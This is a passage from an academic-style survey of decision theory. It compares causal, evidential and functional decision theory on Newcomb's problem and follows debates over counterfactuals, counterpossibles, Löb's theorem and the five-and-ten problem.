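*Two-boxing is irrational* accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a non-backtracking conditional. But a stipulation gives an agent no reason to care about the conditional it defines, and some of the reasons that causal theorists offer depend on the verdict they want. Gallow says that causal theorists want their theory to recommend two-boxing, so it is important that they read the conditionals in a way that gives this result. Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) begins by claiming that Newcomb's problem and similar cases "show the need to incorporate causal distinctions". Someone who thinks that one-boxing is rational will not count Newcomb's problem as evidence of that need.

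Another reason seems more independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states it as the principle that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one. If so, f should hold fixed whatever the act does not influence. Cases without a predictor support this, and one can judge them without having any view about the boxes. Craig recounts one from Nozick in which a man knows that his father was either S, who had a fatal hereditary disease, or T, who did not. The disease also makes people intellectually inclined. The man slightly prefers graduate school to a career in baseball, but choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the disease. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot change who his father was.

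Nozick also thought that one should take only the closed box if the predictor works by looking into the future, because the choice would then affect the prediction. So the rule about influence can support one-boxing too, and does more than restate a preference for two-boxing.

This evidence favors the causal reading, but it doesn't refute Horgan, because his argument requires near certainty that the predictor is right, and nothing in the disease case is nearly certain. The rule that an agent should consider only what is in her power doesn't settle the dispute either, because the two sides' disagreement about f is also a disagreement about what is in her power. In the version with a perfect predictor, Horgan's one-boxer reasons that she can't falsify the prediction, so the only outcomes in her power are $1,000,000 with one box and $1,000 with two. The two-boxer thinks she could falsify it,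 because she assumes that the prediction would stay the same if she acted differently.

*Two-boxing is irrational* accepts the non-backtracking reading but denies that it can justify two-boxing. Its main premise is that an aim one can state only with "would", such as "to get more than I would if I took one box", justifies an act only by generating an aim one can state without "would". For example, if someone aims to earn more than his rival would, and thinks the rival would earn $1 million, he thereby aims to earn more than $1 million. A committed two-boxer expects the closed box to be empty, so she aims to get more than nothing, and she can't deny that she will achieve that if she takes one box. A causal theorist can reject the premise because it relies on the evidential standard in dispute, on which aims are judged by what the agent expects to happen if she acts.

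John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance. Carlson argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (1998) that this combination fails. It certainly fails for anyone who uses Stalnaker's formula, because one-boxing's expected payoff is $979,000 higher when the predictor's accuracy is held fixed.

### Outcomes that depend on chance

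Even if f should hold fixed everything the act does not influence, more than one world may remain. This creates the problem with the $100 bet that returns $1 on heads, where U is zero if no conditional about the coin is true. Gallow explains why Stalnaker's reply about ties does not solve it. On every way of making similarity precise, either "I would lose $99" or "I would lose $100" is true, so their disjunction has probability one. But the formula uses the probability of each conditional separately, and neither is true in any world. Conditional excluded middle makes the weights add up to one only if, in every world, one of the conditionals is itself true. Gallow calls this stronger assumption counterfactual determinacy.

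Lewis rejected that assumption, and in 1981 he proposed a more general formula:

U(A) = sum of P(K) × V(A and K).

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a maximally specific proposition about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Lewis expressed these hypotheses as conditionals about the chance each state would have if she did each act. V(A and K) is EDT's expected value given both the act and the hypothesis. For the coin, the only K that matters is that heads would have a chance of one half if she took the bet. U is then 0.5 × (–$99) + 0.5 × (–$100) = –$99.50.

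EDT's formula can use the same hypotheses: V(A) = sum of P(K | A) × V(A and K). The two theories differ only in whether they condition the probability of K on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box is full under one K and empty under the other, whatever the agent does. Lewis gives each K its present probability of one half, so the expected value of two-boxing is again $1,000 higher.

Lewis's version still requires definite chances, and Joyce doubted that they always exist. Suppose you were to have one more child than you ever actually will. Joyce thinks there is no answer to what her chance of becoming a dentist would be. Sobel and Joyce therefore start from their divided form of imaging. Write w^A(v) for the share of world w's probability that goes to world v when the agent supposes A. Then

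P^A(v) = sum over all w of P(w) × w^A(v), and

U(A) = sum over all v of P^A(v) × V(v).

Where there is no definite chance, Joyce only sets limits on the weight. Suppose the agent is 80 percent confident that S would have a chance of one half if she did A, and 20 percent confident that S would have no definite chance. The weight for S may then be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

Gallow proves that both formulas agree with Stalnaker's under certain assumptions. The assumptions are that in every world, each act would have a definite outcome, and that each outcome combines an act with a state and settles everything the agent cares about. In addition, each K lists the outcome that every act would have, and imaging follows those outcomes. For Lewis's formula, each K contains one conditional of the form A > S, and P(A > S) is the total probability of the K's that contain it. For each of those K's, V(A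 and K) is the value of A together with S, so grouping the K's by S turns Lewis's sum into Stalnaker's. Under the same assumptions, imaging gives S the weight P(A > S), so the Sobel and Joyce formula agrees too.

When outcomes are chancy, Lewis's formula still agrees with Sobel and Joyce's if the chances are definite, imaging assigns probabilities that match them, and the agent has no evidence about the future, such as a reliable crystal ball, that bears on outcomes independently of their chances. Otherwise the formulas can differ, and Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, argues that one such case favors Sobel. Lewis conditions on the act within each K, so the agent still treats the act partly as evidence, whereas with imaging the agent only supposes it.

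### If the laws are deterministic

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past and the laws together entail everything the agent does. A world where she acts differently must therefore have a different past or different laws, even though she seems to influence neither. Lewis keeps the past the same until shortly before the act and allows a small violation of the actual laws, which he calls a miracle. Cian Dorr (2016) keeps the laws and lets the past differ in microscopic detail, while large-scale history stays much the same. For most decisions, it doesn't matter which view is right.

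Dorr's objection to Lewis concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has devoted his career to defending L, a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had given Frank a glass of water, L would have been false and his career would have been devoted to a mistake. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, turns this into a decision problem. Frank would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure that he won't, and he would hate to have spent his life defending a false claim. He should think it probable that if he donated, L would be false, so by the formula he should not donate. Dorr's own account avoids this result but has a similar one, which Schwarz admits is more far-fetched. If Frank had devoted his life to a highly specific and true hypothesis about the past, then on Dorr's account the hypothesis would probably be false if he donated.

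One might reply that donating would not cause L to be false. Sobel defined a conditional that is true only if the consequent is already true and would remain true, or the act would cause it to be true. Applied to outcomes, this conditional restores the case for donating, but Schwarz has another example. Frank must tell Tim whether L is true. Tim will believe whatever he says, and Frank wants Tim's belief to be accurate. On Lewis's account, if Frank denied L, L would be false, and Frank's denial would cause Tim to have a true belief about it. Under the restricted formula, Frank should therefore deny what he knows to be true. If Sobel's restriction excludes conditionals that would otherwise count, it also removes their probabilities from the sum, so the weights add up to less than one, which pulls U toward zero.

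McNamara keeps Stalnaker's formula and attributes the problem to Lewis's fixed standard of similarity. On this view, f must hold fixed the answer to the salient question, as long as that answer does not causally depend on the agent's options and is compatible with all of them. When people discuss Frank's career, the question is whether L is true, so f keeps L true and the glass of water is harmless. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the closed box contains, so the formula recommends two-boxing. Stalnaker has sketched a broadly similar response in an unpublished manuscript.

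In a harder case from Arif Ahmed, H is a detailed proposition about the distant past, and the agent is almost certain of another proposition, L. She knows that H and L together entail that she takes the first of two bets, and that not-H and L together entail that she takes the second.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Second bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |

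If f holds the past fixed, the second bet is better whether or not H is true. Yet she can be almost certain that she will win $1 if she takes the first bet and lose $1 if she takes the second. Adam Elga thinks that anyone who takes both boxes for causal reasons is under pressure to take the second bet, since the same dominance argument supports both choices.

McNamara answers that two questions compete here, one about H and one about L. Fixing the answers to both would rule out one of the bets, so f fixes neither, and every ranking of the worlds is admissible. He divides each world's probability among the rankings that start from it. The probability of "if I took the second bet, I would lose $1" is the total probability of the rankings on which it is true. When all rankings are admissible, this equals the probability that she loses $1 given that she takes the second bet. U therefore equals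 V, and by the formula she should take the first bet. The same method could explain the 50 percent chance that an unflipped coin would have landed heads, even if "it would have landed heads" is neither true nor false.

The proposal depends on which questions can constrain the selection function f. If "Is the predictor accurate?" could constrain it in Newcomb's problem, the formula would recommend one-boxing. McNamara excludes this question because the agent believes she can make the prediction wrong, so the answer plausibly depends on her choice. But the agent can make the prediction wrong only if it would stay the same if she chose differently, which Horgan denies. McNamara can therefore explain how a causal theorist could take both boxes and the first bet, but gives a one-boxer no new reason to change his mind.

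In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow accepts both that the laws would not have been violated if the agent had acted differently and that the initial conditions would have been the same. This fits the idea that the agent influences neither, but it departs from Stalnaker's semantics. No possible world combines the actual initial conditions, the actual deterministic laws and a different act, so Stalnaker's selection function f can't select a world where both claims are true.

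### Counterfactual or causal decision theory?

In 2023 Brian Hedden argued that "counterfactual decision theory", whose simplest form is Stalnaker's formula, differs from causal decision theory (CDT) and is better. Gallow replies that counterfactual decision theory is the most popular version of CDT. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all used counterfactuals. Brian Skyrms preferred not to treat them as primitives, but he accepted a counterfactual reformulation of his theory.

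In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. Throwing your own rock would take some effort, and your rock would deflect the first one and break the window instead. Your throw would cause a good result, but the window will break anyway, so you have no reason to throw. Hedden acknowledges that existing versions of CDT imply this, but thinks it conflicts with their guiding idea of evaluating acts by how likely they are to cause good results. Gallow answers that the relevant causal notion is influence, meaning whether your choice makes a difference to something. You would cause the breaking without influencing whether the window breaks.

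Hedden also argues that CDT ignores the value of an act done for its own sake, such as a pleasant walk, because an act does not cause itself. But CDT's formulas assign a value to each combination of an act and a state, so they include the value of the walk.

His third case has the same payoffs as Ahmed's, but the bets are on Q, the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws entail that you take the first bet. Hedden thinks that CDT must recommend the second bet, because you control neither the initial state nor the laws. Gallow points out that it is impossible to take the second bet while Q is true, so the $10 prize cannot count in that bet's favor. He adds that you can lack control over each of two things without lacking control over their combination. In his example, you choose between two ways of preparing a pair of photons before they reach a filter. Whichever you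 choose, each photon has a 50 percent chance of passing, but the chance that both pass is 41 percent with one preparation and 9 percent with the other.

On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, CDT's advice about Q depends on p, the agent's probability that she will take the first bet. U is 11p – 10 for the first bet and –1 for the second, so the first is better only if p exceeds 9/11. Hedden's theory gives the same result if it uses the same counterfactuals. He and Lewis disagree about whether definite chances exist where outcomes are indeterminate, but Hedden describes his objection to Joyce as only terminological.

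Gallow's historical claim seems right, but it concerns theories whose conditionals hold fixed what the act does not influence. Stalnaker's formula also uses counterfactuals, and it recommends one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is held fixed. A counterfactual theory must therefore restrict the selection function f to recommend two-boxing, whether or not its defenders call the restriction causal.

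## Functional decision theory and impossible antecedents

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it starts from the formula that Gibbard and Harper used to recommend taking both. The formula weights each outcome O by P(A > O), and Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and FDT as three readings of the ">". EDT replaces P(A > O) with P(O | A). CDT uses the probability of O when only the act and its effects change. FDT uses the probability of O when the output of the agent's decision function changes, along with whatever depends on that output. A decision function is a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and observations and returns an act.

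### The rule and its verdicts

Under FDT, the agent chooses the act A with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = A)).

V is utility, P is the agent's probability distribution, x is everything she has observed, and G is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it. FDT(P, G, x) is the variable for the output of her decision function. The "do" operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares state CDT with the same operator but use it to set the variable for the physical act.

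Some arrows in G represent causes, and others represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, which holds when two physical systems compute the same function. A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because that is the sum, although neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, likewise hold that copies of a function give the same result for logical reasons, even under a counterfactual supposition.

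In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so the prediction depends on what that function outputs. Setting the output to one-boxing makes the closed box 99 percent likely to be full, and setting it to two-boxing makes it 99 percent likely to be empty. The expected utilities are therefore the same as EDT's, $990,000 and $11,000. (The paper misprints EDT's value for one-boxing as $999,000 in one place.)

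FDT departs from EDT in the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case where smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. EDT in its standard form recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. The lesion doesn't model the agent's decision, so under FDT its probability is the same whatever her decision function outputs, and she should smoke. CDT also recommends smoking, but it recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent could not consistently take one box and smoke, but FDT recommends both with a single rule.

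### Why the antecedent is impossible

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek restates FDT in terms of imaging. CDT images on the proposition that the agent performs an act, while FDT images on the proposition that her decision algorithm ranks that act highest. Topper (2020) explains the difficulty with this proposition in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. Let d be a deterministic decision function, and let b be the best act in situation x. If d always finds the best act, then d(x) = b. But to compare b with another act c, the agent has to ask what would happen if d(x) = c. A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so there is no possible world where d(x) = c, just as there is none where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Allowing the agent to toss a coin doesn't help, because d then outputs "toss a coin" by necessity.

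Stalnaker's selection function can therefore only return λ, the absurd world where every sentence is true. If d(x) were c, the closed box would be both full and empty. Each conditional of the form "if d(x) were c, O would result" has probability one, so the weights add up to the number of outcomes.

Suppose the agent's function in fact outputs one-boxing. This is a necessary truth, so by centering f always selects the world it starts from, and one-boxing has its usual value of $990,000. For two-boxing, f selects λ, and the formula adds up all four payoffs in Newcomb's problem to get $2,002,000, so it favors two-boxing. If the function had output two-boxing, the formula would have favored one-boxing, by $2,002,000 to $11,000. This perverse advice also depends on the zero of the utility scale, which should make no difference. If we subtract $2 million from every payoff in the first case, one-boxing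 is worth –$1,010,000 and two-boxing –$5,998,000, so the formula favors one-boxing.

Stalnaker excluded impossible antecedents in his 1972 letter, where he said that the probabilities of the conditionals form a distribution except in "the absurd case". This exception hardly matters for ordinary acts, but in FDT it covers every act except the one the agent will choose.

Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles. Lewis's theory, like Stalnaker's, makes them all true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) compares "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" with "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised". Squaring the circle is impossible, so both sentences are true on both theories, although the first seems false.

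Some philosophers accept that all counterpossibles are true, and mathematical practice gives them some support. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, observes that when mathematicians suppose there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If an agent made suppositions about her decision function in this way, he writes, FDT would be doomed, because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. It would then be true that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the box would contain both a million dollars and a round square.

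Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since people already reason sensibly about mathematical claims that may be false. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) gives the example of P = NP, which would make many hard computing problems easy if it were true. We can imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if P equaled NP, and Soares and Fallenstein think this conditional would still seem correct after someone proved that P does not equal NP. The Hobbes sentences support them, because people judge the two differently even though mathematicians settled the matter long ago. But these judgments show only that we distinguish better counterpossibles from worse ones, and FDT also needs a probability for each.

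### Antecedents that are possible

FDT would not need impossible antecedents if ">" were a backtracking conditional about the physical act. There are possible worlds where the agent takes one box, and a selection function that holds the predictor's accuracy fixed is enough to make one-boxing the recommended act. Schwarz points out that FDT would then be a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce understood it.

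On this reading, functional decision theory may no longer recommend smoking in the lesion problem. Gibbard and Harper noticed that renaming the variables turns the probabilities of Newcomb's problem into those of the lesion problem. If f holds fixed the match between prediction and choice, it is hard to see why it should not also hold fixed the match between lesion and choice, and then the agent should abstain. One could let f change the past only where something models the agent's decision, but that would build subjunctive dependence into the selection function.

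The reading also changes FDT's advice about blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose computer program will publish an agent's secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program and sends a threatening letter only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving it. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from a fraction e of those who would refuse. Under FDT, refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average, because an agent whose function output "refuse" would probably never have received the letter. Paying costs $1,000, so an agent who has the letter should refuse if e is below one in a thousand. But if the antecedent is "I receive the letter and refuse", Stalnaker's first condition requires f to select a world where the agent has received it. Refusing costs the agent $1,000,000 in that world, so FDT would advise paying.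 Schwarz thinks the agent should pay anyway, so he would not see this change as a drawback.

Kocurek proposes an antecedent about the algorithm instead. If "My decision algorithm recommends two-boxing" is false, it is impossible only when "my decision algorithm" names the particular function the agent actually uses. If the phrase refers in each world to whatever algorithm she uses there, the sentence is contingent, because she could have used a different one. Kocurek argues that the agent should still one-box and smoke on this reading, and that it suits human agents, who rarely know what their algorithm is. Schwarz similarly suggests that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses A.

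Yudkowsky and Soares reject a related variant of FDT, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They say that the predictor has modeled her actual function, d, so she would have to imagine that model behaving as if d were some other function, which is also impossible. This objection seems to overlook that if she had used another function, the predictor would have studied an agent who used it, so the supposition need not involve anything impossible.

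Their objection is stronger when the other system did not get its copy of the function from the agent. They imagine humans and aliens who independently arrive at the same decision theory. If one human had used a different algorithm, the aliens would still have used theirs. So on Kocurek's contingent reading, that human has no reason to treat the aliens' choices as depending on her own, whereas under FDT she does.

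Kocurek acknowledges that the antecedent also becomes impossible for an agent who is certain which function she uses and keeps that certainty while supposing a different output. He thinks artificial agents with access to their own source code may be like this. Such an agent could avoid the contradiction by giving up the certainty under the supposition. It would reason that if it had acted differently, its code would have been different, and it would have read different code. But the supposition then changes the agent's origins, which can also change the supposed payoffs. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that the left path pays $10 and the right path $5. A program that went right after that experience might be most likely to exist in a world where the right path usually pays $100. An agent that judged the right path by that world would choose it, even though the left path pays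 more in its own.

### The five-and-ten problem

A program might try to do without other worlds and use material conditionals, which it can prove by ordinary mathematics. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can fail. A program that prefers more money must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of the statement S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise.

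1. Suppose S is provable. Then the program takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its antecedent is false.
3. This reasoning is itself a proof that if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a sufficiently strong formal system that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S.
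5. So the program finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

The program takes the smaller bill even though everything it proves is true. It makes the mistake Stalnaker warned against in 1968, accepting a conditional because its antecedent is false. Here, accepting the conditional also leads the program to decline the $10, which makes the antecedent false and the conditional true.

Stalnaker's conditional would not help the program, because it improves on the material conditional only when the antecedent is false but possible. The program's output is a mathematical fact, so "it takes the $10" is impossible. f therefore selects λ, and "if it took the $10, it would get nothing" is true, as it was with the material conditional.

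Soares and Fallenstein studied a version of updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT, that avoids the trap by searching in a different order. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that some act leads to each one, and returns the first act it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it looks first for an act that leads to $10, and it can prove that taking the $10 does. Only a proof that taking the $5 also leads to $10 could mislead it. Such a proof would depend on a proof that the program does not take the $5, but the program would take the $5 if it found such a proof. If arithmetic is consistent, the program cannot find one.

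The protection works only when the procedure evaluates its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein also apply the procedure to a program that always chooses Low, where High, Med and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. The axioms prove that this program does not choose Med, so they also prove that if it chooses Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best act available.

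A more serious limitation for Stalnaker's formula is that the procedure looks for acts that are certain to lead to an outcome, so it doesn't produce the probabilities that expected utility requires when outcomes are uncertain. Soares and Fallenstein say that getting these probabilities would require conditioning on a false statement about the program's output, and that such a statement has probability zero.

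### Impossible worlds

Many philosophers who think that some counterpossibles are false add impossible worlds to the theory. Stalnaker's theory has only one, λ. With more, f could select a world where the agent's function outputs two-boxing, the closed box is empty and most other things are normal.

In 1997 Daniel Nolan proposed that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, which preserves the logic of ordinary conditionals. Kocurek notes that an agent who stays certain of which decision function she uses violates this condition. She treats an impossible world where her actual function recommends two-boxing as closer than the possible worlds where she uses another function that recommends it.

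Huang and Wen further divide impossible worlds into those that break a metaphysical necessity but obey classical logic and those where logic fails. They can therefore say that if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal, because the supposition does not change the logic. It is unclear where a false claim about a decision function belongs. If it belongs with the gold example, classical reasoning still applies, so some part of arithmetic must be false there to avoid a contradiction, and the theory does not determine which part. If it belongs where logic fails, the model can assign truth values to sentences in any way, so the contents of the box are equally undetermined. Huang and Wen's system achieves its aim of describing which inferences are valid, but it does not fix the selection function that a decision-maker would need.

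Impossible worlds may also make an agent's probabilities incoherent. Schwarz argues that an agent who supposes a false output will presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms entail that the supposition is false, so she would be certain of the axioms but not of what they entail, which violates the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from constraints on preference, applies to FDT, but the theorem assumes that probabilities remain coherent under supposition.

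Kocurek replies that the laws of probability are stated using the theorist's "not" and "and", which need not mean what the agent means by hers. An agent can be certain of what she would express as "A and not A" while the theorist's contradiction, that A is true and is not true, still has probability zero. This reply makes the weights add up to one, provided the theorist defines the outcomes so that exactly one holds in each world, but it does not determine what the weights are. Kocurek suggests that the agent treat a counterpossible as a shift in what her words mean and check the consequent under reasonable reinterpretations. He grants that context must determine which reinterpretations are reasonable, and that the problem therefore "lingers".

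### Dependencies supplied as input

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid these questions by putting the dependencies into the graph G. The "do" operator changes one variable and recalculates those downstream, so the probabilities add up to one without a complete world in which the algorithm gives an output it doesn't actually give. CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl explained how to infer causes from observation and experiment. No comparable method exists for logical dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar. Kocurek reports that the philosopher William MacAskill, in a 2019 critique, also saw FDT's reliance on counterpossibles as a major problem.

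Soares and Fallenstein had already tried a graph of this kind and found two obstacles. One is recognizing the agent's algorithm in the physical world, since an opponent may run the same algorithm in another programming language, or copy the agent's choice 80 percent of the time and do the opposite otherwise. The other is working out how a change in one algorithm's output affects other algorithms that correlate with it but never refer to it. Schwarz similarly asks whether an agent who supposes that her own function gives a different output for one problem should hold fixed its outputs for other problems. If she doesn't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of choosing differently in another problem.

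*Operationalizing FDT*, a recent post, tries to fill the gap. The agent draws a graph by intuition, then revises it until it fits the dependencies among her probabilities for logical facts. Facts she already knows have probability one, so they show no dependence. For these, she can return to an earlier state of belief, or count two facts as dependent if the shortest arguments for them share structure. When she evaluates an act, she also forgets any observation downstream of her decision, such as a blackmail letter she has already received. The post concedes that a proper formalization would remove the intuitive first step.

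The post also concedes that several graphs can fit the same probabilities but imply different effects for the same change. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow in either direction between the decision function and the prediction fits the correlation between them. If the arrow runs from the prediction to the function, setting the function's output leaves the prediction unchanged, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. The post replies that realistic graphs contain many more variables, and that some further dependence among them will usually reveal the arrow's direction.
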